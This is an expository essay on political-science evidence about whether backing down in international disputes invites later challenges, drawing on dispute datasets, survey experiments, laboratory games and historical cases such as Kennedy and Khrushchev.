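Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo's 2015 study tests this question better than earlier studies did. They looked at whether a new dispute started, using a standard data set of 2,332 *militarized interstate disputes* between 1816 and 2001. These are incidents in which one state threatens, displays or uses force against another.

The unit of analysis is an ordered pair of countries in one year, so Argentina as a possible challenger to Britain in 1982 and Britain as a possible challenger to Argentina are separate observations. The order matters because a government that has just backed down may seek a fight to repair its image, as the Ford administration did over the *Mayaguez*. Clare and Danilovic found that among long-standing rivals, countries that had backed down were more likely to start the next dispute. If the order were ignored, disputes a country started itself would look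 like evidence that others had lost respect for it.

A country gets a bad score if it yields in a dispute without using force, and a good score if it uses force and achieves all its aims. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo ignore stalemates, compromises and lost wars because observers could read them either way. Egypt, for example, lost the 1973 war against Israel militarily but impressed people by daring to fight it. Each score starts at 1 in the year after the event and falls by 0.1 a year, so it reaches 0 after a decade.

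A second measure gave similar results. It adds up a country's retreats over the past ten years, subtracts its victories, and divides by all its disputes, with recent disputes counting more. For example, a country might have a retreat two years ago (weight 0.8), a stalemate four years ago (0.6) and a victory six years ago (0.4). Its score would be (0.8 − 0.4) / 1.8, or about 0.22, on a scale from −1 for only victories to 1 for only retreats.

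| Comparison | Yearly risk of a new challenge |
|---|---|
| Yielded last year, against no retreat in ten years | More than 2.5 times as high |
| The same, allowing for how many disputes the country has had | More than twice as high |
| The same, leaving out the country it yielded to | About 60 percent higher |
| Yielded over territory last year, new challenge over territory | More than 15 times as high |
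| Won by force last year, against no such victory in ten years | About a third lower |

The second row addresses much of Fearon's objection to Huth. The comparison group in the first row includes many countries that had no disputes in ten years and so had no chance to back down. Controlling for the number of past disputes lowers the estimate, so some of the first figure reflected how prone to disputes these countries' surroundings were. When Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo kept only countries with at least one dispute in the past decade, backing down still made a substantial difference. The result also held when they counted only new disputes in which people died.

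The third row bears on Schelling's larger claim. The 60 percent rise in challenges from other countries suggests that they also learn from a concession, though less than the country that won it. Former opponents are a small share of all possible challengers, so the increase for them must be much larger than the average in the second row.

A retreat over territory strongly predicted new challenges over territory. A retreat over something else predicted them much more weakly, and that link could have been due to chance. Transfer therefore seems high within one kind of issue and lower between kinds. Disputes over who should govern a country followed the same pattern, but disputes over policy did not, possibly because that category mixes very different disputes.

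The figure of 15 is large partly because the baseline is low. Most pairs of countries have no territory to dispute, so their risk of a territorial challenge is close to zero. A country that has just yielded over land has already faced another country that wants its land, so part of the increase probably reflects unsettled borders.

The risk of being challenged stayed about as high after the leader who had backed down left office. This counts against the idea that a new government starts with a clean record, though it could also mean that something lasting about the country, such as poverty or an exposed border, leads to the challenges.

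Countries that had won by force faced fewer challenges, and uninvolved countries seemed to take slightly more notice of a victory than the average challenger did. A defeated opponent knows best how hard the victor fights, but it also has a grudge. Victory is poor evidence of resolve, however, because it also shows military strength. The Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia in 1968 counts as a victory, for example, but most governments already knew that the Soviet army was large. The effect of victory also appears only after allowing for how many disputes a country has had, since countries that win fights tend to get into many of them.

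Even so, these results are hard to reconcile with Mercer's theory, in which a state can gain from winning but loses little by retreating before an adversary. They fit better with Press's theory, which covers only what happens once a crisis has begun.

### How large is a doubled risk?

Even a doubled risk of being challenged can be small. The data contain about 12 or 13 disputes a year on average. The number of states grew from about two dozen in 1816 to some 190 in 2001, and a reasonable average is 70. A typical country was therefore the target of a new dispute about once every five or six years, or roughly 0.18 times a year. The chance that any particular country would challenge it in a given year was well under 1 percent.

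If backing down doubled the rate at which all other states challenged a country, it would add about 0.18 disputes in the first year. The effect fades by a tenth of its initial size each year, so the ten-year total would be about 5.5 times that, or about one extra dispute.

The true number is probably lower. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo calculated the doubling for a country with typical values on the other factors, and a typical pair of countries are far apart and hardly ever fight. They used a probit model, in which the same push raises a low risk by a larger proportion than a high one. The following figures assume a push that exactly doubles a risk of 0.1 percent:

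| Yearly risk before the retreat | Risk after it | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% (distant countries) | 0.2% | 2.0 |
| 1% | 1.7% | 1.7 |
| 5% (hostile neighbors) | 7.6% | 1.5 |

Most disputes are between countries near the bottom of this table, so half an extra dispute over the decade is a better guess for an ordinary country. Many disputes consist of a threat or a show of force that goes no further.

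These estimates help with *n*, the number of challenges that a retreat would cause, which was the hardest number to estimate in the earlier inequality. In the island example, fighting was worthwhile only if it prevented at least three challenges, and an *n* of one half is far below that. But *n* grows with the number of disputes a country is exposed to. If a retreat raised the risk by half, a great power that faces two challenges a year would face one more in the first year and five or six more over the decade. On these estimates, fighting for reputation would rarely be worthwhile for an ordinary country, but it sometimes could be for a country with commitments all over the world.

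In a 2016 War on the Rocks article, Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo argued that reputation matters most to countries with widespread commitments, which can't keep forces everywhere and need to prevent several challenges from arising at once. But they considered losses on the scale of the Korean War far too great a sacrifice for reputation at a time when the United States had no rival comparable to the Soviet Union.

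Power and geography also matter more than whether a state has backed down before. Backing down had a smaller effect than many of the traditional factors, though slightly larger than the difference between a pair of full democracies and a pair with one full autocracy. The effect of being neighbors was so large that it is left off the graph comparing the other factors.

### Weak states yield, and weak states attract challengers

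Even if nobody learned anything from a retreat, retreats could still predict challenges if some countries are weak in a way that the data don't record. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 countries, 200 have a hidden weakness. The weak ones yield 30 percent of the time and the others 3 percent, so 60 weak countries and 24 others yield. The next year, 12 percent of the weak countries and 3 percent of the others face a challenge, whether they yielded or not. As a result, 9.4 percent of the countries that yielded face a challenge, compared with 4.4 percent of those that didn't, even though reputation has no effect in this example.

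The example depends on a strong hidden weakness, one that makes a country ten times as likely to yield and four times as likely to be challenged. To produce a doubling in challenges, a hidden weakness would have to at least double both risks on its own, after researchers have controlled for everything they can measure.

Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo controlled for national capabilities, alliances, distance, democracy and great-power status. But their index of capabilities combines population, economic size and military factors, so it would have made Russia look formidable in 1909, when its army was unready for war.

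They also compared each pair of countries only with itself in other years, and yielding still predicted later challenges. The comparison controls for anything about a pair that stays the same, such as geography, an old hatred or lasting poverty. It doesn't control for a temporary weakness like Russia's, or for weakness caused by the retreat itself, as when Czechoslovakia lost its border fortifications in 1938.

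Two results count somewhat against hidden weakness as the explanation. A retreat over trade or policy doesn't predict territorial challenges nearly as well as a retreat over territory does, though a country with a weak army should attract challenges of every kind. The effect was also sometimes weaker when Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo widened their measure to include countries that had fought and lost. If challengers care only about strength, these countries should be at least as tempting as those that gave in without a fight, but if challengers care about resolve, the willingness to fight should partly protect the loser. This evidence is modest, since a country that lost a war may have nothing left worth demanding, or may have its conqueror's army on its soil.

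A cleaner study would need retreats that happened for reasons unrelated to the country's strength or interests, and those are very hard to find. For example, a narrow election might replace a government that would have stood firm with one that backs down. But the new government may also be less willing to fight next year. In that case, a challenger who looked only at the current government would act the same way as one who studied the country's record of backing down. Almost any cause of a retreat may last long enough to affect the next dispute.

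### Did anyone measure reputation?

In *Doubling Down on Reputation* (War on the Rocks, 2016), the political scientist Dianne Pfundstein Chamberlain argues that Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo did not measure reputation. The variable they call "reputation" records how earlier disputes ended, so in her view they have shown only that states that are good at winning disputes find themselves in fewer of them. Treating those outcomes as reputation, she argues, requires believing that all states draw the same conclusion from a dispute, which could be anything from a war to a quarrel over fishing rights, and apply it in the same way years later. Often the parties can't even agree on who won.

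She is right about the variable, but her description fits the findings about victory better than those about retreats. The main measure of a bad record covers only countries that gave in without using force, so it doesn't measure performance in war.

She also requires more agreement among observers than the argument needs. If half of the governments that notice a retreat draw a lesson from it and the rest ignore it, the average risk of a later challenge still rises. When observers disagree about who backed down, the recorded outcome is a less accurate measure of what they think, which would normally make a real effect look smaller. *The Credibility Myth Revisited* concludes that the findings are invalid, but that goes too far, because the link between retreats and later challenges would be worth knowing about even if it had another cause.

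Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo's article in War on the Rocks came out eight days before her objection, so it isn't a reply, but it contains some of the evidence about beliefs that their statistics lack. They write that before the 2003 invasion, Saddam Hussein doubted that Americans would accept many deaths to overthrow him, because of what the United States had done in the past. He recalled that it had left Lebanon "immediately when some marines were killed." Its decision not to march on Baghdad in 1991, its withdrawal from Somalia and its fear of casualties over Kosovo reinforced his view.

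Pfundstein Chamberlain uses Saddam Hussein to argue the opposite. By her count, between 1945 and 2007 the United States carried out every threat it made in a crisis to force another state to change its behavior, but after the Cold War most of these threats failed. Saddam expected the Americans to attack and resisted anyway. She explains this by dividing resolve into the willingness to start military action, to bear losses once fighting begins, and to inflict violence on the enemy. A superpower risks little by bombing a weak country, so doing it repeatedly is weak evidence that it would accept a long ground war.

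In both accounts, despite their differences, Saddam expected the Americans to start a war but doubted that they would sacrifice much to finish it. According to Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo's evidence, he based this doubt on two decades of American conduct in other countries. The United States thus seems to have had a reputation for being willing to start wars but not to sustain them. The case also suggests that a measure based on giving in without a fight misses retreats like the one from Lebanon, which came after American troops had been deployed and killed. Even if the United States had always carried out its threats, that would not have changed what Saddam concluded from that withdrawal.

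## What do people infer from past behavior in experiments?

Saddam Hussein explained his doubts about American resolve by pointing to the US withdrawal from Lebanon, but few leaders leave a record of their reasoning, and statistics on later challenges don't show what anyone believed. They also can't fully separate a country's retreat from the weakness that may have caused it. Experiments address both problems. In a simple version, a researcher invents a country, tells half the participants that it backed down in its last dispute and the other half that it stood firm, and asks everyone how likely it is to stand firm now. Chance decides who reads which version, so weakness can't have caused the retreat.

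Participants who read only that a country backed down may guess that its army is small, and for that reason think it less likely to stand firm next time. Researchers can prevent this by also describing the country's army and what it has at stake. Any remaining difference between the two groups should then come from the country's past conduct.

### Comparing two countries

*How Do Observers Assess Resolve?* (2019), by Joshua Kertzer, Jonathan Renshon and Keren Yarhi-Milo, reports a *conjoint experiment*, in which participants read short profiles made up of several attributes whose values the researcher sets at random. American adults read about pairs of countries in a dispute and judged which was more likely to stand firm. The profiles varied the countries' military capabilities, stakes, signals in the present dispute, conduct in earlier disputes and type of government, among other things.

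Because the experiment randomizes each attribute independently, researchers can estimate an attribute's effect by comparing all the profiles that have it with all those that don't. In a hypothetical example, if participants picked countries that had stood firm before 56 percent of the time and countries that had backed down 44 percent of the time, the estimated effect of past conduct would be 12 percentage points, averaged over strong and weak countries and over high and low stakes.

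Participants relied heavily on capabilities, stakes, current signals and past conduct to judge resolve, so the researchers called them "intuitive deterrence theorists." They also expected democracies to be less resolute than dictatorships, although many political scientists had argued that democracies make more credible threats.

Power and interests mattered a great deal to participants, as Press would expect. Past conduct also mattered, even though participants already knew the balance of forces and the stakes. This is evidence against the strong version of current-calculus theory, at least as a description of how ordinary people think.

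Press could reply that his theory is about leaders in a crisis. A survey participant loses nothing by guessing wrong, and reads a short list of facts in which an old retreat takes up as much space as the size of the army. A general planning a war has thousands of facts to consider and may never think about the retreat unless someone mentions it, so the list probably makes past conduct more prominent than it would be in a government's deliberations.

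Telling participants what a country has at stake could also make reputation look less important than it is. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo argue that observers use a country's record partly to judge its stakes. If so, participants who are told the stakes don't need the record for that, and an official who has to guess at them might learn more from the same retreat.

### A game with money at stake

People may not act on the opinions they give in surveys. In *The Effect of Repeated Play on Reputation Building*, Tingley and Walter (2011) had Princeton students play a version of the chain-store game for money. A defender faces a series of entrants, one at a time. Each entrant decides whether to challenge, and the defender decides whether to fight. One in three defenders is "committed," meaning that it earns more by fighting. Entrants know these odds and see how the defender responded to every earlier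 challenge, but they don't know which type they face. The researchers called the players "first movers" and "second movers" to keep them from thinking of business or war.

An uncommitted defender earns 300 points if the entrant stays out, 160 if it gives in to a challenge and 70 if it fights. Fighting therefore loses it 90 points now, but it gains 140 points each time a later entrant stays out as a result. In theory, these payoffs imply that entrants should challenge about 36 percent of the time once uncommitted defenders begin to mix fighting with giving in. An uncommitted defender will mix only if both choices give it the same expected total, so the 90 points lost now must equal 140 times the chance that fighting keeps the next entrant out. That chance is 90/140, or 64 percent, so the next entrant challenges the remaining 36 percent of the time.

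Some students played games with four entrants and others played games with eight. In theory, reputation should be much more valuable in the longer game. The table compares the theory's predictions with the students' choices, counting only defenders who had not yet backed down.

| Situation | Prediction | What the students did |
|---|---|---|
| First of four entrants | About 36% challenge | More than 80% challenged |
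| First of eight entrants | Nobody challenges | Most challenged |
| Uncommitted defenders against the first three of eight | All fight | Most gave in to the first, and more fought the next two |
| Uncommitted defenders late in either game | Give in more and more often | Kept fighting until the next-to-last entrant |

The length of the game made little difference, though in the first round uncommitted defenders were 24 percentage points less likely to fight when they faced eight entrants than when they faced four. According to the earlier inequality, a government should fight more readily when a retreat would bring more challenges, but few of these students seem to have made that calculation. If officials are similar, a government with four commitments might fight for its reputation about as readily as one with eight.

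The students did care about reputation, however. In separate one-round games, where a reputation is useless, uncommitted defenders fought just 8 percent of the time, which means few of them enjoyed fighting for its own sake. Entrants were also significantly more likely to challenge a defender who had backed down than one who never had, and from the third entrant on they tended to stay away from defenders who had never backed down. Uncommitted defenders who fought in the first round earned less in that round but more in later ones.

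Tingley and Walter found that much of the departure from the theory came from differences between people. Nearly half of the defenders never tried to build a reputation. Some explained in a questionnaire that they took the 160 points every time because it was the larger payoff, without considering later rounds. Others fought almost every time. Even after four repetitions of the whole game, about half of the uncommitted defenders facing eight entrants still gave in to the first.

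Late in the game, students may have kept fighting because they lost little by it. If the last entrant challenges 36 percent of the time, an uncommitted defender earns the same on average by fighting the next-to-last entrant as by giving in. In the eight-entrant game, entrants ended up challenging at close to that rate, so defenders who fought too often at that point got almost no sign that they were making a mistake. Some may also have disliked looking weak. One student advised fighting until the last round because "no one's going to see the results of your action" after that.

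Early entrants may have had good reasons to challenge. Most uncommitted defenders gave in to the first challenge, so an entrant who expected this was right to try. Some entrants also thought the game was unfair, because an entrant who stayed out earned 95 points while the defender earned 300.

Tingley and Walter think their results may help explain why studies of real disputes disagree. Someone who looked only at the first rounds would conclude that reputation hardly matters, while someone who looked only at later rounds would conclude that it matters a lot. They also consider the experiment strong evidence that reputation building works, which is fair as a finding about people. But in the game, a defender has the same type and payoffs in every round, and every entrant sees exactly what the defender did, so transfer in the earlier model's terms is 1 by design. The experiment therefore can't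 test whether transfer is high between real disputes, which is what critics mostly doubt.

### Hawks and doves

In the laboratory, everyone can agree on whether a defender backed down, but in politics people can disagree about whether a given action helped or harmed a country's reputation. Ryan Brutger and Joshua Kertzer studied these disagreements in 2018, combining survey experiments on short fictional scenarios with automated text analysis.

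They found that the public cares about its country's reputation, but that people understand "reputation" differently depending on their general attitude to foreign affairs. Hawks, who favor the use of force, worried about the damage from inconsistency, such as making a threat and not carrying it out. Doves worried just as much about the damage from belligerence. Eisenhower and Senator Green disagreed in roughly this way about what the allies would think of a war over Quemoy.

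A leader who says that the country's reputation is at stake may therefore persuade hawks to support a war and strengthen doves' opposition to it. The study doesn't show that either group is right about what foreigners think, so a dove may be wrong to expect that a war would make the country look like a bully.

### After the withdrawal from Afghanistan

The American withdrawal from Afghanistan in August 2021 let researchers compare what Americans expected foreigners to conclude with what foreigners said. Republican congressman Michael Waltz asked why China or Russia should think that President Joe Biden, having abandoned Afghan allies, wouldn't also abandon Taiwan or Ukraine. In early 2022, D. G. Kim, Joshua Byun and Jiyoung Ko surveyed people in the United States, South Korea and China, and reminded a randomly chosen part of each sample of the withdrawal.

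Good Authority's *Did the U.S. withdrawal from Afghanistan harm U.S. credibility?* (2023) reports that Americans who read a reminder of the withdrawal expected foreigners to have less confidence in American military support. The effect was small but statistically detectable. In South Korea and China, the reminder had no detectable effect on whether people thought the United States would defend its allies in general or South Korea in particular.

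Some participants also read that leaving Afghanistan could let the United States move military resources to East Asia. South Koreans and Chinese who read this were more confident in American promises than those who did not. The result held on nearly every question, though the small increase in South Korean confidence about a war within the next ten years could have been due to chance.

The difference between the countries resembles the contradiction Press found between how leaders judged their enemies and how they expected those enemies to judge them. Like those leaders, ordinary Americans overestimated the reputational damage, but here the researchers measured both the expected and the actual judgments instead of inferring one of them from archives.

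The finding of no effect in East Asia is weaker evidence than it seems, because the experiment varied only whether people were reminded of the withdrawal. The withdrawal had been world news a few months earlier, so many people in the group without a reminder had probably already decided whether to lower their opinion of American resolve. If so, both groups would have given similar answers even if the withdrawal had damaged America's reputation. Participants in Kertzer, Renshon and Yarhi-Milo's experiment, by contrast, first learned about the earlier retreat during the study, so that design can detect a change of opinion that a reminder would miss. The extra confidence among people who read about military resources is easier to interpret, since that argument was probably new to many of them.

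The survey asked about the retreat from Afghanistan, which was not a formal treaty ally. Good Authority notes that people in Taiwan or Ukraine, which have no defense treaty with Washington either, might have drawn a different lesson. India is closer to Afghanistan and might have found less comfort in a shift of American forces to East Asia. Defenders of reputation could say that South Korea was too different a case. Kim and his colleagues answer, following Press, that if a government gains credibility only in nearly identical cases, it will hardly ever be worthwhile to keep a commitment for the sake of credibility.

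In a historical parallel, Ronald Krebs and Jennifer Spindel found that most European allies welcomed the American withdrawal from Vietnam because they expected the United States to devote more money and attention to defending Europe. The allies were judging American promises partly by the resources the United States now had available to keep them. Schelling's theory doesn't easily explain this reaction, because it includes the credibility lost in a retreat but not the troops freed by it.

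A later experiment with South Korean citizens, *Reassuring allies in times of crisis* (2025), tested signals the United States can send during a crisis. Conventional military signals, nuclear signals and diplomatic statements of support all made a significant difference. The experiment varied current US conduct but not the US record, so it doesn't show whether a bad record would have weakened those signals. Still, an ally's government can ask for them whatever the United States did in the past.

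### Do officials reason like the public?

Almost all of these participants were ordinary citizens or students, and none was deciding whether to start a war. The central claim about deterrence concerns officials in rival governments, so the answers of Chinese citizens are at best indirect evidence about the Chinese leadership. The public's beliefs also matter, because voters can punish a leader who backs down and push an ally's government to seek other protection.

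Kertzer compared studies that gave the same experiment to elites and ordinary citizens, and found that the two groups tend to respond very similarly to the same new information. In a 2018 study by Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon, members of Israel's parliament and the Israeli public both thought a country more resolute when its leader made a public threat or mobilized troops. The politicians disagreed with one another, and their views on foreign policy explained this better than their military or political experience did. Hawks and doves in parliament apparently interpreted the same signal differently, much as citizens do.

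That study was about present signals. *Dovish Reputation Theory*, a University of Pennsylvania dissertation, deals more directly with backing down. It includes survey experiments on the general public and members of the British Parliament, along with statistical and historical evidence. It concludes that, other things being equal, backing down harms a state's reputation for resolve, although fighting can harm it too if the public shows signs of war-weariness.

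Officials and citizens may respond similarly to a retreat but make different decisions, because they may start from different beliefs. Suppose, with invented numbers, that news of a retreat lowers everyone's estimate of the chance that a defender will stand firm by 0.19. Officials who started at 0.54 would then put the chance at 0.35, and citizens who started at 0.75 would put it at 0.56. A challenger with as much to gain as to lose attacks when the chance is below 0.5, so the officials would favor a challenge and the citizens would not.

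Officials also know much more than a survey can tell its participants. An intelligence analyst has years of files on a foreign leader, including how he behaves at home. McManus and her co-authors argue that a leader's domestic choices can shape his international reputation, perhaps as much as his past foreign policy does. One more retreat may therefore change an analyst's opinion much less than that of a citizen who knows only what the survey says. But an analyst will also notice and remember retreats that citizens never hear about.

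Governments also decide in groups. Tingley and Walter argue that leaders probably vary in ability and temperament as much as their students did, since admission to Princeton is also highly competitive. But a leader who ignored the future would usually have advisers to point this out, while the students played alone. Advisers can also make mistakes worse if they share an exaggerated fear of looking weak. An experiment in which officials decide together, using a realistic file on an adversary, would be a better test than giving each of them a questionnaire.

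## Does a reputation attach to the leader, the regime or the state?

When Eisenhower decided to defend Quemoy in September 1958, he had a little over two years left in office. If Chinese and Soviet leaders took the decision as evidence about him personally, it lost most of its value when Kennedy succeeded him in January 1961, but if they took it as evidence about the United States, Kennedy inherited the reputation it had earned.

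Whether a reputation attaches to the leader, the regime or the state can determine whether it is worth fighting for. In the earlier island example, a war had to prevent at least three challenges to be worthwhile. If the war prevents one challenge every two years, it prevents five over a decade, which is enough to justify it. But if the effect ends when the leader leaves office two years later, the war prevents only one. If reputations are personal, departing leaders therefore have less reason to fight, while new leaders have more because they must build a reputation from nothing. Citizens can also repair the damage from a humiliating retreat by replacing the leader responsible.

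Jervis complained in 1982 that scholars had neither theory nor solid evidence on whether observers would expect a bold president's successors to be bold too. Most later writers assumed an answer. Renshon, Dafoe and Huth (2018), in *Leader Influence and Reputation Formation in World Politics*, reviewed 42 prominent works and found that 69 percent attached the reputation to the country and 21 percent to the leader.

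### Changing the leader in a survey

One theory is that observers attach a reputation to whoever has the most influence over the decision, because that gives the most accurate forecasts. If a dictator decides alone, his record is a poor guide to what his successor will do. If a parliament, a party or an army constrains every leader, the country's record remains useful after the leader changes. By the same reasoning, the reputation of an AI agent might attach to its developer, its model or one version of that model.

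In August 2014 Renshon and colleagues asked 1,804 Americans to read about a territorial dispute between Country A and Country B and estimate how likely A was to back down. Some read that A had stood firm in its last two disputes with B, and others that it had backed down. The researchers also randomly varied whether A's leader had been in office during those disputes, whether he had "complete" or "very little" control over foreign policy, and which country was stronger. A second survey in 2015 used the same design with a detailed scenario of a crisis between the United States and Iran, based on a war game.

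Participants put the chance that Country A would stand firm at 80 percent if it had done so before and 35 percent if it had backed down, so A's record had an effect of 45 points. The part of this effect that remains after a change of leader is due to the country's reputation, and the rest is due to the leader's. When leaders had complete control, the effect was 51 points under the same leader and 28 points under a new one, so a little over half of it remained after the change.

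| Scenario | Effect of past conduct | Part lost with a new leader, if leaders have very little control | Part lost with a new leader, if leaders have complete control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countries A and B | 45 points | 16 points | 24 points |
| United States and Iran | 34 points | 5 points | 11 points |

The last two columns support the theory, since replacing a powerful leader mattered more in both surveys. But replacing a leader with very little control still removed 16 points in the first survey, which is a lot if observers care only about accuracy. Participants may have thought that a new leader meant other changes in the country. The split for Iran is also uncertain, because the paper's 38-point effect of the record under a new leader is hard to reconcile with its overall effect of 34.

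The surveys cannot separate the state's reputation from the regime's, because anything that outlasts a leader counts as "the country" in their design, including the ruling party, the constitution and the army. A country's leaders may also resemble one another because they went to the same schools or belong to the same social group. Observers would then be right to expect similar conduct from the next leader, even if each leader had complete control of policy.

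### Kennedy and Khrushchev

Danielle Lupton argues in *Reputation for Resolve* (2020) that each new leader acquires a personal reputation, separate from the predecessor's and the state's. Observers know little about a new leader, so they give early statements a lot of weight. They then compare the leader's conduct with those statements, and the opinion they form is hard to change. In her survey experiments, a state's past conduct influenced how participants judged its new leader, but it did not override what the leader said and did.

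Her historical evidence comes from how Khrushchev judged two American presidents. She used translated Soviet documents, so the case covers Soviet judgments, which Press's Western archives could not. Khrushchev was the observer throughout, although Soviet power was growing between the Berlin crises of 1958 and 1961.

Khrushchev came to regard Eisenhower as resolute, partly because of his record as a general in the Second World War. Kennedy talked tough in his campaign, but in April 1961 he let an invasion of Cuba by American-backed exiles fail at the Bay of Pigs rather than send American forces to save it. At the Vienna summit in June he tried to show that he would fight for Berlin, but Khrushchev took his words there, and his actions afterward, as signs that he would not. Khrushchev still held this opinion when the missile crisis began in October 1962, and only repeated firm responses changed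 it. Lupton found no sign that he judged either president by party.

Debs, Blankenship and colleagues (2023), in *Roundtable Review 14-12*, accept that leaders have reputations of their own but raise several doubts about the evidence. Kathleen Powers, one of the reviewers, notes that Lupton's participants chose which information to open. Nearly 87 percent looked at the leader's statements in the first stage, but only 60 percent looked at behavior in the second and 45 percent in the third. The results about behavior therefore describe people who chose to look at it. This selection may be realistic, because officials also stop looking once they have made up their minds.

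Khrushchev was also selective, stressing Eisenhower's firmness over Taiwan and seemingly ignoring his weaker response in Iraq. At a summit in Geneva, he thought Eisenhower was deferring to Dulles and drew his conclusions from Dulles's resolve instead. This fits the theory that reputations attach to whoever has influence, since Khrushchev looked to the man he thought was in charge. But he may already have believed that the Americans were resolute and looked for someone who confirmed it.

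It is also unclear how much these opinions affected what Khrushchev did. He issued Berlin ultimatums to both Eisenhower, whom he thought resolute, and Kennedy, whom he thought weak, and he let both lapse. He put missiles in Cuba only under Kennedy, but by then the United States had already tried to overthrow the Cuban government. Skeptics can accept that Khrushchev thought less of Kennedy and still argue that power and interests explain his policy.

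Another reviewer, Jennifer Spindel, notes that the case includes three major crises in less than five years. She asks whether a decade between crises would have made the state's reputation matter less and the leader's matter more. She also asks how many resolute leaders it takes to make a resolute state. Brian Blankenship suggests that if a country keeps choosing leaders who back down, observers may conclude that its voters don't mind and expect the same from the next leader.

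### Reputations earned at home

A new leader usually has no record in international crises, but may already have one in domestic politics. In August 1981 President Ronald Reagan fired 11,345 striking air traffic controllers, although the public sympathized with them. An aide to the speaker of the House later reported that Soviet officials were impressed.

Goldfien, Joseph and McManus (2023) argue in *The Domestic Sources of International Reputation* that such choices should matter abroad under two conditions. The first is that the costs resemble those of war. Their model represents this as the probability that the leader's sensitivity to costs is the same in both situations, much like *r* in the earlier model. The second is that the leader cares enough about the domestic issue. A weak leader may fight in a minor crisis just to look tough, so observers learn less from it. A leader facing mass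 protests is probably too worried about losing power to think about foreign audiences, so his response tells observers more about him.

In their main experiment, 1,878 participants read about possible leaders of a fictional dictatorship, Arcadia, and judged whether each would use force against the United States. The researchers varied each leader's past choices at random, with these effects:

| What the leader had done | Increase in the share who expected force |
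|---|---|
| Fought in an earlier international crisis instead of conceding | 26 points |
| Violently repressed protests, killing 2,000 people, instead of telling police to stand down | 24 points |
| Killed the previous leader in a coup instead of taking over after a natural death | 11 points |
| Refused to compromise on health reform | 7 points |

In a smaller follow-up about a future Chinese leader, repressing protests had about two-thirds of the effect of standing firm in a crisis. But the effects of domestic choices could accumulate, because the average leader has to decide how to respond to a protest every 1.4 years, while the average country has faced an international crisis only once every 11 years since the Second World War.

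In the experiment, resolve means willingness to use military force, which is narrower than willingness to bear the losses of a fight. A leader who has protesters shot may simply seem cruel, and the main losses fall on other people. He might readily start a war but give up once he began to suffer losses himself. The experiment also has no condition in which a new leader takes over, so it shows that people judge leaders by their domestic conduct but not how much of that judgment would carry over to a successor.

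### Why rivals test new leaders

If leaders differ in resolve, a change of leader makes a state harder to predict. Wolford's *The Turnover Trap* (2007) models crisis bargaining in which a state's successive leaders may differ in resolve. Each leader knows his own resolve but others do not, and his conduct affects his chances of staying in office. A rival may press a new leader in the hope that he is weak, while the new leader may act tougher than he is to avoid a reputation for weakness. This behavior makes war more likely, even though both would rather avoid it.

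The earlier two-type model shows why a newcomer has so much to lose by backing down. If he has no record, one retreat is enough to make the evenly balanced challenger attack. If a leader has already stood firm three times and then backs down once, the estimated probability that he will stand firm next time is still 0.73.

Evidence from real disputes fits this prediction. *Leaders, States, and Reputations* (Wu and Wolford 2018) found that disputes were most likely to escalate to force soon after a new leader took office, and that the risk then declined. The pattern appeared where the two sides could expect further disputes. This makes reputation a more likely explanation than inexperience, since an inexperienced leader should blunder whether or not he expects to face the same rival again. The decline could still be partly due to turnover, if leaders who escalate recklessly are the first to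 lose power.

Wu and Wolford found the same pattern after changes in political institutions, so it seems that reputation attaches to the regime and that a new regime must rebuild it. Governments may sometimes want such a break. When Stalin's successors denounced him in 1956, American officials wondered whether the new leaders hoped to gain respectability abroad by breaking with the past.

How a leader comes to power also matters. Wu, Licht and Wolford (2021), in *Same as the Old Boss?*, studied strategic rivals from 1918 to 2007 and found that the risk of escalation fell over a leader's tenure for only two kinds of newcomer:

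- **Democratic leaders from outside the previous governing coalition.** Voters have replaced the people behind the old policy, so the predecessor's record says little. Kennedy was a leader of this kind.
- **Autocrats who inherit the previous ruler's coalition.** Binghamton University's *Turnover test* gives the example of Bashar al-Assad, who succeeded his father in 2000. Licht explains that such an heir is secure enough to look abroad and free to depart from his predecessor's policies.

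A new democratic leader from the same party as the last one inherits much of the predecessor's reputation because rivals expect the same decisions. Rivals may not test an autocrat who has just seized power because his hold on office seems too insecure to make it worthwhile, so the lack of a test doesn't show that he has inherited his predecessor's reputation.

Renshon and colleagues' theory predicts that reputations attach more to the leader where leaders face fewer constraints. They cite three earlier studies, on sanctions, trade and military disputes, in which changing leaders had stronger effects in more authoritarian countries. In her experiments, Lupton found no evidence that democracy affected how resolute a leader seemed. Her result is consistent with the earlier studies, because a dictator and a prime minister could seem equally resolute even if only the dictator's reputation disappeared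 when he lost power. Lupton suggests that a personalist dictator's reputation may become the state's especially quickly, which would make the two hard to tell apart until he fell.

Expected successors can also cause war before they take office. In Wolford's *Wars of Succession* (2018), a rival may try to lock in a settlement that a more aggressive successor would otherwise reopen, by attacking a current leader it knows prefers peace.

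### Why the dispute data show no fresh start

Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo found that a country's risk of being challenged stayed about as high after the leader who had backed down left office. This need not contradict the evidence for personal reputations, because the studies measure different things. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo counted new disputes among all pairs of states, most of which have little reason to follow each other's politics, while Wu and Wolford looked at whether disputes escalated. A new leader could therefore face as many challenges as the old one but be more likely to fight over them.

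The survey results also suggest that the difference in challenges would be small. If a new leader inherits 55 percent of the effect of a retreat, as in the first survey, the forecast probability that the state will stand firm in the earlier model is 0.35 under the old leader and 0.44 under the new one. The evenly balanced challenger attacks both. Only challengers whose cutoff lies between 0.35 and 0.44 would attack the old leader but not the new one.

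Such a difference is easy to miss. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a typical country faces 0.18 challenges a year, that a retreat doubles this rate, and that a successor inherits 55 percent of the increase. Leaders who had backed down would face about 72 challenges in 200 country-years, and their successors would face about 56 in the same number. If the two rates were equal, chance would produce a gap that large about one time in six. If rivals also tested new leaders, the extra challenges under successors would shrink the gap.

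In the roundtable, Lupton describes her 2018 study of when states and leaders next became targets in international crises. Leaders who had responded firmly were less likely to become targets again. A state's firm responses also helped, but the effect was weaker and faded sooner. This supports the view that reputations attach to leaders, but the difference may also reflect timing, since a leader's record is usually more recent than a state's and recent events should count for more whoever was in charge.

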